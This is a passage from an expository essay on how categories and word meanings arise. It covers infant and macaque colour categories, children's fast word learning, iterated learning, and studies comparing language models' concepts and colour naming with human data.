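Both sides now expect learners to group similar things together, and both accept that this can make a vocabulary more informative even without conversation. Imel and colleagues also predict that adding communication would bring the chains closer to the limit and might preserve more distinctions, as Carr and colleagues would expect. Terry Regier, who worked on the 2015 study, later worked with Carlsson and colleagues on simulations that support the view that a drive toward simplicity can produce informativeness as a by-product. The two sides still disagree about whether learners have a separate preference for informative vocabularies when they don't need to communicate.

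We can't tell from the existing chains, because most of them began with random vocabularies, which either bias would make more orderly. A better experiment would start with vocabularies that are already orderly. Researchers could first ask one group of people how similar various circles look, and choose a set for which four quadrants are more informative than four bands. They could then teach quadrants to the first person in some chains and bands to the first person in others, show each learner only some of the circles, and let words disappear.

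If learners care only about simplicity, the quadrants should turn into bands and words should disappear. If they strongly prefer informativeness, the quadrants should survive and the bands should slowly turn into quadrants. Chains that settled on four bands would suggest a mixture, with learners keeping all the words but using them in the simplest way. The chains would have to continue well beyond the first two people who agreed, to check that the result was stable.

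A parallel set of chains, in which pairs of people used the words to pick out circles for each other, would show how much communication adds. If the chains without communication kept their quadrants, this could show that learners bring a preference for such categories to new words, but adults might have acquired that preference from a lifetime of trying to be understood.

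## Which categories exist before anyone is taught a word?

Adults who learn invented words in a laboratory have already spent a lifetime using real ones, so it is hard to tell which of their categories they learned from other people. Monkeys and babies a few months old can't name anything, so if they group things as adults do, words can't be the source of those groups.

### Colours before colour words

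Babies tend to look longer at something that seems new. *Biological origins of color categorization* (Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues, 2017) used this tendency to find out how babies divide up colours. The study tested 179 babies aged four to six months, according to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*. It used 14 colours, with a separate group of babies for each of 13 pairs (*Infants look longer at colours that adults like when colours are highly saturated*). Each baby saw one colour of a pair in eight trials, then both colours together. If babies could tell the two apart but did not look longer at the new one, they were treating both as the same kind of colour.

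The babies divided the colours into five groups: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These groups centre on much the same hues as colour words do in the 110 languages of the World Color Survey. The boundaries between the groups probably come from biology. The eye has three types of colour-detecting cone cell, and the visual system compares their signals in two channels, one roughly red-green and the other blue-yellow. Skelton, Maule and Franklin (2022), in *Infant color perception*, report that four of the five boundaries fall where one of these comparisons switches from one side to the other. The spectrum has no gaps, so shared eyesight explains these groups better than structure in the world does.

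Brain activity also suggests an early boundary between green and blue. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues studied babies aged five to seven months in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants* (2016). Part of the babies' visual system responded more when a colour alternated between green and blue than when it alternated between two greens, although both changes were equally large on a standard colour scale.

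But these early groups don't determine a child's vocabulary. Most of the languages that Kay and Maffi counted have one word for both green and blue. Scientific American's *Are Colors Innate or Learned?* gives the example of Vietnamese, in which *xanh* describes both the sky and grass, so a child learning Vietnamese uses one word for two colors that the babies told apart. English has separate words for pink, orange and brown, which a child has to learn even though they were not among the babies' five groups.

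It is also unclear how much of this is innate. Nearly all the babies in such studies came from rich, industrialised countries. Early experience can affect colour vision. Skelton, Maule and Franklin describe a study of Norwegian adults in which those born above the Arctic Circle, where the winter twilight is purplish, were better at telling purples apart and worse with greens.

### Monkeys that don't agree

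Macaques are a useful comparison because they have almost the same colour vision as people but no language. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, trained four of them on a memory task with 64 colours. A monkey saw a coloured disc, waited less than a second, and then chose one of four discs by looking at it. It earned a reward only if it chose the one that matched exactly. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

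The researchers were interested in the mistakes because a monkey with a category for green should tend to remember a slightly unusual green as more typical than it was. English-speaking adults make mistakes like this around four colours, roughly pink, orange, green and blue.

Garside and colleagues concluded that the monkeys had no colour categories in common, although the animals at first seemed to share two, one peach and one teal. Some neighbouring colours in the set might simply have looked more alike than others, and this uneven spacing could also have made mistakes cluster. To test this, the researchers checked which way the mistakes went. A monkey with a category for green should mistake an unusual green for a typical one more often than the reverse, whereas both mistakes should be equally common if the two greens just look alike. The monkeys' mistakes fitted uneven spacing better.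 When the researchers reanalysed data from people, they found signs of both uneven spacing and real categories.

One monkey did seem to have its own category, for pea green. Garside and colleagues take this as evidence that monkeys can form colour categories but need something else, such as language, to agree on them. One animal is weak evidence for that claim, and even this monkey's mistakes fitted uneven spacing better overall. It also had a small injury to its visual cortex, although the researchers kept the colours out of the affected part of its view.

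The monkeys' lack of agreement doesn't prove that people need language to agree. Human brains differ from macaque brains in many other ways, and the people in the study were adults who already spoke English. The babies are a more direct test, and they seemed to have categories without words. Garside and colleagues reply that babies of that age have already been exposed to their culture for months.

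The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The babies' boundaries mostly follow the two cone channels, and in both monkeys and human adults, remembered colours drift away from both ends of one of those channels. Babies could therefore be responding to an unevenness in early vision that monkeys share, which Garside and colleagues would not count as a category. *Categorical Perception in Infancy* reports that Skelton and colleagues found that distances on a standard colour scale did not predict which colours the babies treated as new, but the macaque study gives reason to doubt that such scales are uniform enough to rule this explanation out.

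*Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement* (Feibes, Loggia and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of whether experience could give monkeys more categories. The researchers spent nine years teaching two macaques the colours and shapes of 12 objects, which came in six hues, each in a lighter and a darker version. In a memory task like the earlier one, each animal's mistakes then clustered around four to six colours, compared with two for untrained monkeys. The two animals' clusters were centred on somewhat different colours, even though both had learned the same objects. The researchers couldn't tell how far these clusters were real categories. If they were, monkeys can form categories around colours that matter to them without any words, but learning the same objects isn't enough to make their categories match.

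### Cats, dogs and shared names

Animals and objects give babies more cues for sorting than colours do, because they have many features that occur together. Babies start to sort them very early. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found visual categories in the brains of two-month-olds, in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age*. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* reports that, in studies of where babies look, they become able to tell faces from objects at some point between four and ten months.

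The best evidence that such groups come from the world is an experiment with cats and dogs, which Robert French and colleagues describe in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization by 3- to 4-Month-Old Infants* (2004). After seeing pictures of several cats, babies treated a dog as something new. After seeing several dogs, they did not treat a cat as new. The researchers attributed this to the pictures, in which the dogs varied more than the cats, so most cats fell within the range of dogs the babies had seen. When the researchers chose pictures in which the cats varied more, the pattern reversed. The babies were the same age and nobody taught them anything, so the change must have come from what they saw. However, the group they formed from the dog pictures was not yet the adult concept of a dog, because it also included cats.

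Hearing names can change how babies group things, even before they can say them. Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Sandra Waxman tested babies aged three and four months in *Categorization in 3- and 4-Month-Old Infants* (2010). The babies saw a series of pictures from one category. Those who heard a naming phrase with each picture later treated a new member of the category differently from something outside it, while those who heard tones did not. In a later study, the same researchers found that lemur calls helped babies of this age as much as speech did, but no longer helped at six months. So at three months the sound may just make babies pay attention in a way that helps them notice what the pictures have in common, and it probably doesn't work as a name.

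By ten months, the names babies hear can affect which categories they form. In *Labels can override perceptual categories in early infancy* (2008), Kim Plunkett, Jon-Fan Hu and Leslie Cohen showed babies cartoon drawings that fell into two groups. Babies who heard no names formed the two groups, and so did babies who heard a different name for each group. When the researchers used two names at random, the babies formed no groups. When every drawing had the same name, the babies treated them all as one group.

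A shared name can therefore lead babies to ignore a difference they would otherwise have noticed. Other people's categories could start to replace a child's own in this way. However, the drawings were new to the babies and differed in only a few ways. A shared name alone would probably not make a baby treat cats and chairs as the same kind of thing.

Names may affect colour perception in a similar way. In *Colour perception changes with basic colour word comprehension*, Forbes and Plunkett (2023) tested children aged 12 and 19 months. In one experiment, the children saw two squares on a background whose colour was close to the boundary between blue and green. One square's colour was on the same side of the boundary as the background, and the other's was on the opposite side. Children whose parents said they understood colour words responded to colours near the boundary very differently from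 those who didn't understand them. Because the researchers compared different children, they can't be sure that the words caused the difference.

Even adults' colour boundaries can shift. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026), adults played a game in which they hit each coloured block with whichever of two swords, such as a blue and a green one, matched it better. When the researchers shifted the range of colours, the boundary between the players' choices moved partway with it. A boundary measured in one task may therefore partly reflect the colours the researchers chose to show.

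### The argument from fast word learning

A toddler who has heard someone call one animal a cow can often point out another cow. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* that this would be impossible unless children already had a fairly small set of possible meanings in mind.

A word could cover any selection of the eight objects from earlier, for example, which makes 2⁸, or 256, possible meanings. Learning whether the word covers another object rules out half of the remaining meanings. A learner with no preference among meanings therefore has to hear about all eight objects to be sure of the right one.

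Wentworth and Lorell imagine a child who sees the world as a picture made of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide them into those that a word covers and those that it doesn't. Picking out one of these ways takes 2^1,000,000 bits of information, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Even if each example supplied a million bits instead of one, the child would still need about 2^999,980 examples.

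Wentworth and Lorell conclude that children must do most of the work of forming a category before they hear the word for it. A child who has already noticed that cows resemble one another only has to attach the word "cow" to that group. They hope to identify these groups using natural latents, a mathematical account of features that different minds would find in the same data.

The calculation shows that children need strong preferences of some kind, but not that the world supplies them, or even that the set of possible meanings is small. A commenter on the post made this point by imagining two people from Earth who want to meet somewhere in the galaxy. If one says "the moon", the other knows which moon to go to, although the galaxy has countless others. Similarly, a child could be able to learn a vast number of meanings but find the right one quickly because adults and children expect the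 same few.

A meaning with a prior probability of p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to identify. If a child gives "cow" a probability of 1 in 32 before hearing the word, five bits are enough, however many unlikely meanings share the remaining probability. The learner that favoured single-feature rules was in this position. It ruled nothing out in advance but needed only a few examples to find the size rule likely. Wentworth largely accepted the objection and suggested saying instead that only a small set of meanings has a substantial prior probability.

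Iterated learning offers another explanation for why children learn existing words so easily. Suppose one word has a 99% chance of passing from each generation to the next, and another, which takes more examples to learn, has an 80% chance. The first has an 82% chance of surviving 20 generations, and the second has about a 1% chance. The words children hear today are the survivors, so they should be easy to learn even if most possible words are not.

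This weakens any inference from existing words to what people can learn in general. But the bottleneck can't explain fast learning by itself. If learners had no preferences, every word would need an impossible number of examples and none would survive. The bottleneck can only select words that suit preferences people already have, wherever those come from.

### How fast do children learn words?

Children learn words less quickly than the argument suggests. In *What does it take to learn a word?*, Samuelson and McMurray describe experiments in which two-year-olds heard an unfamiliar word and easily picked out the unfamiliar object. Five minutes later, they did no better than chance when tested on the same words. They remembered more if they had explored the objects beforehand, and by two and a half, children reliably remembered such words after brief exposure.

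Picking the right object may also be easier than it sounds. Researchers who put small cameras on toddlers' heads found that often only one or two objects were in view when a parent named something. Parents also tend to name whatever the child is already looking at. Toddlers are drawn to new things and to things in their mother's hands, so they can often choose correctly without working out what the speaker means.

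Without this help, even adults find the task hard. *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events* (Schoener, Johnson and Suanda, 2025) describes a study in which adults watched silent videos of parents talking to children, with a beep in place of one word. Only 17% could guess the word, even when it was a common noun. Seeing several unclear scenes for the same word didn't help, although in another study it did when the videos showed the child's view.

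Schoener and colleagues then tested whether people learn anything from unclear scenes. They took pages from children's picture books, removed the text and paired the pictures with invented words, each standing for an English word such as "apple". Adults rarely worked out the exact meaning. But even those who failed had learned roughly what the word was about, because they could usually tell which of two new pictures was more likely to go with it.

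Many of children's words may stay at this stage for years. According to Schoener and colleagues, children don't use even an early word like "bottle" quite as adults do until early adolescence, so a child who points to the right bottle may not yet share the adult concept. If the world helps people learn words, we would expect words for containers to take longer, because containers don't fall into natural groups.

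Slow learning doesn't help a child who has no preferences among possible meanings. A century has fewer than 2^32 seconds, so even a new example every second for a lifetime would barely change the calculation. But it does undermine the claim that there are few possible meanings. Five yes-or-no examples can pick out one of at most 32 equally likely meanings, while a thousand can in principle pick out one of 2^1,000. If children take years to learn a word fully, they could be choosing from an enormous set.

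Colour words are a particular problem for the idea that children only need to attach words to groups they already have. *Categorical Perception in Infancy* describes two-year-olds who understood no colour words but could learn the names of toy dinosaurs that differed only in colour. Yet children learn colour words late and gradually. One reason may be that an adult who says "red" while holding a cup could be talking about the cup, and young children pay more attention to an object's shape and size than to its colour. A child who already has the right group in mind may therefore not realise that the word refers to it.

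The same problem comes up with animals. A child who hears "dog" while looking at the family pet could take it as the pet's name, a word for dogs or a word for all animals. When a reader asked how children choose the right level of generality, Wentworth and Lorell didn't yet have an answer.

### Telling the explanations apart

Children might manage with few examples because the world offers only a few sensible groups, because people share the same priors, or because words that were hard to learn have died out. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions:

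| Test | The world offers few groups | People share priors | Hard words have died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach children words for clear natural groups that no language names | They learn them easily | They learn them easily only if the groups suit human priors | They often find them harder than existing words |
| Let other animals or machines group the same things without human words | They form the same groups as people | They form different groups if their priors differ | No prediction |
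| Show babies things that cluster differently | They form different groups | They mostly keep the same groups | No immediate change |

The first test would be the most useful for judging the effect of the bottleneck. Researchers would have to match the new words with existing ones for how often children heard them and how clearly the groups stood out. If children learned both equally well, there would be little evidence that generations of teaching had filtered the vocabulary. A large advantage for existing words would suggest that this filtering had happened, provided the children didn't already know the concepts behind them.

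There is some evidence on the second test, but mainly for colour, where the world offers little structure. The macaques saw colours much as people do but didn't form the same categories, which suggests that colour vision alone isn't enough to produce them. What a learner uses colours for may also matter. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* found colour categories similar to people's in a network trained to recognise objects. A network trained to tell natural scenes from man-made ones organised colours quite differently. But even the first network isn't a clean test of the world's influence, because people chose which objects it learned to recognise.

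On the third test, the experiment with cats and dogs supports the view that the world shapes concepts. The babies formed different groups when shown different pictures, just as adults' invented words followed the gaps in Perfors and Navarro's squares. For colour, researchers would need to compare babies from very different surroundings who haven't yet learned any colour words. If babies in a forest, a desert and a city all had the same five colour groups, the likely reason would be shared eyesight.

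The history of words could provide a further test. If the bottleneck removes words that are hard to learn, the hard words that survive should mostly be common ones, as irregular English verbs are. Researchers could check whether words for awkward groups of things, such as "bottle", are also mostly common.

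## Do language models escape the teaching bottleneck or inherit its results?

Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive about human minds to limits on people's time, on the computing power of a single brain, and on communication between brains. Machines need not share these limits, so he expects them to develop a different kind of intelligence.

### Three human limits

A human lifetime provides far less than a million hours of experience, so people have limited data and need biases that lead to good guesses from few examples. The amount of data a machine gets depends mostly on its builders' goals and budget, and Griffiths notes that getting more data is often easier than designing good biases.

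His example of limited computation is the Rubik's cube. A computer with a gigantic table of shortest solutions can solve the cube from any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and work toward intermediate goals, such as completing one side. These methods can be explained in a short booklet, whereas the table has too little structure for anyone to summarise.

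The size rule and the arbitrary list for sorting eight objects differ in a similar way, and a learner with plenty of memory could use either. If human concepts are compact only because people have limited memory and time, machines might not need the same concepts. Griffiths points out that Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't tell what goal the moves served.

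Limited communication gives people a reason to teach and to use language. Griffiths cites the suggestion that language is compositional because people have limited time to pass on what they know. Machines that can copy data and learned states from one another might not need teaching or language. But he expects machines to learn more like people when they face similar limits, for example when software has to adapt quickly to a new user.

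But machines have limits too. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so a table with just one byte for each would fill 43 million one-terabyte drives. Programs that solve the cube instead combine much smaller tables with a search.

### Which limits apply to language models?

Language models have more data than people. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20. Llama 3, a 2024 family of models, learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. That is at least tens of thousands of times as much.

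Copying a model removes the bottleneck. A model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a copy of the weights preserves every word and category, including ones that no student in the alien language experiment could have worked out from examples. But a new model trained from scratch has to learn its categories again, mostly from text.

A language model also has limited room for what it learns. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* compares tens of terabytes of training text with a finished model measured in gigabytes. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight. It could not have stored all that text word for word, so it had to find patterns.

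Even 15 trillion tokens of training text leave gaps. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which can form some 270 quintillion sequences of four, and the training text could include at most one in 18 million of them. Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but the model still has to handle many sensible sentences that were not in its training text, just as the students had to name unfamiliar pictures. The word "dog" will have appeared in that text millions of times, but there may be only a few examples of a rare tool or an obscure beetle.

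Training can also favour simple patterns. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found that neural networks learned compact colour categories more easily than scattered ones. However, Smith's simulations with 81 learning rules showed that networks can favour very different patterns depending on how they learn, so a category that is simple for a model may not be simple for a person.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, used the Information Bottleneck to analyse the internal activity of a language model, OLMo2 7B, over the course of its training. They measured how much information this activity carried about the text the model had just read (complexity) and about the text that came next (accuracy). The model first became better at representing what came next. It then gradually discarded details of what it had read, and approached the theoretical limit on efficiency.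 The researchers used a simplified version of that limit and mostly looked at single tokens rather than long passages, so we can't be sure how close to optimal the model was.

By this measure of efficiency, a distinction is worth keeping if it helps the model predict what people write next, even if it would be useless for anything else.

### How human categories come with the text

Suppose a model learning from Cantonese stories doesn't distinguish maternal from paternal grandmothers, and the words for the two are equally common. The best it can do is give each word a probability of 50%. Training penalises a model by log₂(1/p) bits when it gave the next word a probability of p, so this model's penalty is one bit each time one of the two words appears. A model that keeps track of the side of the family gets almost no penalty whenever the story has made the side clear.

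With enough text, this penalty can overcome a strong bias. If a learner with Carr and colleagues' simplicity prior needed 1,000 extra bits to describe the Cantonese distinction, about 1,000 clear mentions of a grandmother would offset that. Neural networks don't explicitly calculate with such priors, but they can also learn distinctions that go against their biases if they see enough examples. The students learning the alien language had far fewer examples, so their biases mattered much more.

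A model can therefore learn a category that it would never have formed by itself. The Cantonese words for grandmothers had to be easy enough for generations of children to learn from what they happened to hear. A model trained on Cantonese learns those same words, even though its training would have let it learn much harder ones.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. It assumes that what people write depends on hidden variables that humans can interpret, such as topic, tense and sentiment. Under this assumption, a model that learns to predict the next token approximately represents a weighted mixture of the log-probabilities of these variables, given the text so far. This explains how a model could recover human concepts from text, but the argument assumes that such concepts produced the text.

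A model can also inherit more categories than any one person could learn. Xie and Alanwar report that a 20-year-old American knows roughly 42,000 words. They also cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam's point that people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use both words, because experts can tell the trees apart. A specialist word only has to be learnable by the specialists who use it, and a model can learn from botanists, sailors and Cantonese grandparents at once.

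Text is less useful for learning what things look like. Xu and colleagues compared Llama 3's representations of objects with ones based on people's judgments of similarity. The two differed most on colour, followed by texture and shape.

### Robins, penguins and clusters

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models organise things as people do, using more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion weights. The human data came from experiments by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people see a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

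The researchers examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, rather than asking the models questions. They grouped similar embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched those categories, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Each layer of a model produces new embeddings, and the score at the best layer was typically about 0.55.

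That is far from perfect, but it shows that the embeddings contain a good deal of information about human categories. The result is less clear for the models' initial embeddings, which don't yet take context into account. Shani and colleagues give an average score of about 0.45 for these, but their detailed results list every model below 0.3.

Small and older models can also find the broad categories. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60. The older systems Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn from the words that tend to appear near one another, did about as well as many modern models do at their best layers. The score for OLMo, which has seven billion weights, rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. These broad categories seem to be easy to learn from text. We would expect this whether models inherit the categories from people or the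 text describes a world in which birds resemble one another.

The evidence that models capture typicality was weaker. The researchers measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models but 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec, an older model. The low correlations may therefore reflect how modern models arrange their embeddings more than what information the models contain.

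### A compression score that favours the models

Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. They gave each way of grouping the items a score, with lower scores being better:

I(X;C) + β × D

Here I(X;C) is the number of bits that knowing an item's group provides about which item it is. D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and β, the weight on D, was 1. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. The researchers suggest that people accept less efficient concepts in return for richer meaning and more flexible reasoning.

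However, the models had a large advantage, because D is measured with their own embeddings. The researchers also formed the clusters using k-means, a method that tries to make D as small as possible. Suppose a model's embeddings place four animals along a line, with a robin at 0, a bat at 1, a penguin at 4 and a seal at 5. K-means would put the two flying animals together and the two swimming animals together, while people might separate birds from mammals:

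| Grouping | Bits | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin with bat, penguin with seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin with penguin, bat with seal | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The human categories score worse here only because they don't match the model's arrangement of the animals. If the positions came from people's similarity judgments instead, birds and mammals might well score better. K-means doesn't minimise the number of bits, so it won't necessarily score better in every comparison, but the method favours it over the human categories.

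The score also adds bits to squared distances, so the result depends partly on how widely a model spreads out its embeddings. Doubling all the positions in the example would quadruple D without changing the categories.

Other studies have found that human categories are efficient when the measure of lost information is based on what people see or need to predict. For colour words, Zaslavsky and colleagues based the measure on estimates of how people perceive colours. In *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2024) studied classic experiments in which people sorted things into two categories, and counted errors both in reconstructing an object's features and in predicting its category. In an experiment with drawings of rocket ships, their best model of efficient compression explained 93% of the variation in people's answers. They adjusted two settings to fit those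 answers, and earlier theories fitted slightly better, so the result doesn't prove that people compress optimally, but it makes it hard to call human concepts inefficient in general.

Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation, among 13 models, between their score and results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Conklin and colleagues' measure of efficiency, which is based on predicting text, did correlate with performance on six benchmarks. Thirteen models is a small sample, but tight clusters of embeddings may have little to do with useful concepts.

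### Asking the models

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found the same mismatch in typicality in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, which used the same human data, mainly with a very small model, Gemma 3 270M. They also tried sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. They counted words as similar if the words shared many active features. This measure hardly correlated with human typicality and was no better than ordinary embeddings at recovering the broad categories.

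But a single word's embedding may not show everything a model knows about a concept. Xu and colleagues took the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 that Shani and colleagues had tested and gave it definitions instead of single words. They first showed it examples of definitions matched with words. With 24 examples, it named the right thing 89% of the time. Its representations of the definitions also placed things in the right human category 91% of the time, though this was easier than finding the categories from scratch, because the method compared each thing with a prototype of every human category. The representations also matched people's ratings of particular features, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82.

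Models also do much better on typicality when researchers ask them about it directly. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate the typicality of members of eight categories, such as fruits and vehicles, in five languages. They compared its ratings with how often people named each item when listing members of the category. The average correlation was 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but only 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese data came from children, which may partly explain that low correlation.

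This study also provides some evidence that models inherit the habits of particular communities. When speakers of two languages agreed more about typicality, the model's ratings in those languages tended to agree more too, with a correlation of 0.65. If the model had learned only what is true of fruits and vehicles everywhere, its ratings shouldn't have matched these differences. But the five languages give only ten pairs, and Portuguese stood out in both the speakers' and the model's ratings, possibly for different reasons.

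Newer models still differ from people when they have to choose what to say about a concept. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as emotions, social situations and verbal associations, and checked whether models and people gave the same types of answer for the same words. The correlation between models and people never exceeded 0.38, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people. The models relied more on verbal associations than people did, and less on emotions and other inner states.

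Larger models weren't reliably closer to people on this task. But when the researchers asked models to rate words on given dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to colour, the best models' correlation with people came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. Models therefore seem to contain a lot of information about how people think of these words, but don't use it in the same way when they aren't prompted for it.

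The models' lists also resembled one another more than they resembled people's. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest this may be partly because developers train models on overlapping text and in similar ways. If so, models could agree without having found the categories that any intelligent mind would find.

Models may have tidier categories than people, even though Shani and colleagues' compression score is poor evidence of this. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared how people and eight language models judged situations involving 15 emotions. The models reproduced the broad relationships between the emotions, but their judgments separated the emotions much more sharply than people's did. The models also varied less than people did, and giving them different demographic personas changed their answers without making the overall structure more human. Marti and colleagues found that people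 have many versions of even a common concept, so a model could capture a word's usual meaning but little of this variety.

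## What happens when AI systems learn from one another?

Language models get most of their categories from human text, so they are poor evidence of what categories AI systems would form on their own. Researchers have tried to find out by having AI systems teach one another or invent words together, much as people did in the alien language experiment.

### Chains of small networks

The early experiments used small neural networks that started with no language. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) had two networks play a game. A speaker saw an object with features such as colour and shape and sent a short string of meaningless symbols. A listener then had to pick that object out of several. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers replaced both networks with untrained ones, which learned from the old speaker's messages before playing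 the game themselves. They repeated this for 80 generations.

The researchers scored each language by whether similar objects had similar messages. A blue circle and a blue square differ in one feature, so their messages should differ in about one symbol. A score of 1 means that differences between messages perfectly match differences between objects. Pairs that the researchers never replaced learned to play almost perfectly, but their languages had the lowest scores. Replacing the speaker, the listener or both made the languages more structured.

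The bottleneck was the short time the new speaker had to learn, since the old speaker named every object for it. To see why this mattered, Ren and colleagues gave untrained speakers ready-made languages to learn. The speakers learned a perfectly structured language faster than a shuffled version that scored 0.21. When they learned a poorly structured language, their own messages were at first more structured than the ones they were learning from, and only matched them later. If training stops early, the next generation inherits the more regular version. With too much training this advantage disappears, and with too little the new speaker learns nothing from the old one.

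Other researchers got weaker results. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (Perkins, 2021) reports only a modest gain in structure, much smaller than in older simulations whose learners used explicit grammar rules. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), networks had to communicate how many objects of each of two kinds there were. Compositional languages took over when the networks received the two numbers as separate codes joined together, and largely did so when they received an image, but did not develop under a third encoding of the same information. A chain of learners can therefore only produce structure that the learners can easily find in their input.

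### Colour words among networks

Efficient vocabularies can emerge without chains, as Chaabouni and colleagues showed with their colour game. The speaker could use up to 1,024 words for 330 colours, enough to give each colour its own name. The listener heard one word and had to choose between the right colour and one other. Although no network learned from an earlier one, the vocabularies stayed about as simple as those of human languages.

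The networks' vocabularies were simpler than the game required, which led to a few mistakes. In games of medium difficulty, the most successful pair of networks was right 98.8% of the time with a vocabulary that used 2.68 bits. A vocabulary that the researchers made by clustering the colours was 100% accurate but used 3.75 bits.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this simplicity to the use of separate words. When they made the messages more continuous, so that a message could fall between two words, the vocabularies grew more complex and eventually stopped being efficient. This makes sense, because a speaker that can send any numbers could just send the colour's coordinates and would have no reason to group colours.

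An efficient vocabulary can still be unlike any human one. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial colour vocabularies by picking a typical colour for each word at random and assigning the surrounding colours to that word. All were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, often closer than real languages. But 38% were quite unlike any language in the World Color Survey.

The researchers then compared three ways of training networks. Some pairs only played a colour game like the one in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020), where the listener earned more the closer its guess was to the right colour. Some chains only learned from earlier speakers, and others did both. Each new speaker in a chain learned from 300 examples, some of which could be repeats, so on average it saw no more than about 60% of the 330 colours.

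| Training | Complexity of the vocabularies |
|---|---|
| Communication only | Often well above the range of human languages |
| Learning from earlier speakers only | Mostly toward the low end or below, with about 6% reduced to a single word |
| Both | Within the human range, even when networks could use 100 words |

The combination also made vocabularies more like human ones. Carlsson and colleagues started chains with the artificial vocabularies that least resembled real ones, and the vocabularies' average distance from the nearest real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, where 0 means identical. With three colour words, most chains ended with a system like those of real languages, although a different system is slightly more efficient in theory. The researchers suggest that cultural evolution reaches the human-like system more easily.

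These results are weak evidence of what machines would do by themselves, because the networks received each colour as a position in a space modelled on human vision and were trained most on the colours that people are thought to mention most. Carlsson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which details of the training were essential, and that their networks communicated without any of the context that people rely on.

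### Can language models name colours?

In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) ran similar tests with language models, which have already learned a great deal about human categories. They first asked 39 models to name the colours of the World Color Survey in English. The models came from six families (Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-2) and ranged from a GPT-2 model with 224 million weights to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

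The researchers gave the models one colour at a time, as three numbers for its red, green and blue light, and had them choose from 14 words such as "red", "peach" and "maroon". They then compared the answers with those of American English speakers. No model matched people perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 came close. Many others did badly, and their vocabularies were often simpler than English. Larger models generally did better, as did models that had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Llama 3.3 was both large and instruction-tuned but still didn't match English well.

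Some models grouped the colours in ways that resembled other languages more than English. The largest OLMo 2, for example, produced a system like that of Mayoruna, one of the languages in the World Color Survey. These models may have human-like colour categories without having learned the exact boundaries of the English ones.

Training on more text was not enough to fix this. Imel and Zaslavsky tested the largest OLMo 2 at different points in its training. Its match with English improved only slightly over up to six trillion tokens, then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage that included examples of instructions. Perhaps the model had already learned something about colours but could not use it to answer questions until then.

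Showing the models actual colours instead of numbers helped some of the smaller models but not the larger ones. All four of the best models did worse when the researchers replaced the red, green and blue values with CIELAB coordinates, which better reflect how people see. That would be surprising if the models perceived colours as people do. They probably did worse because red, green and blue values are common on web pages, often next to the names of colours.

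### Chains of language models

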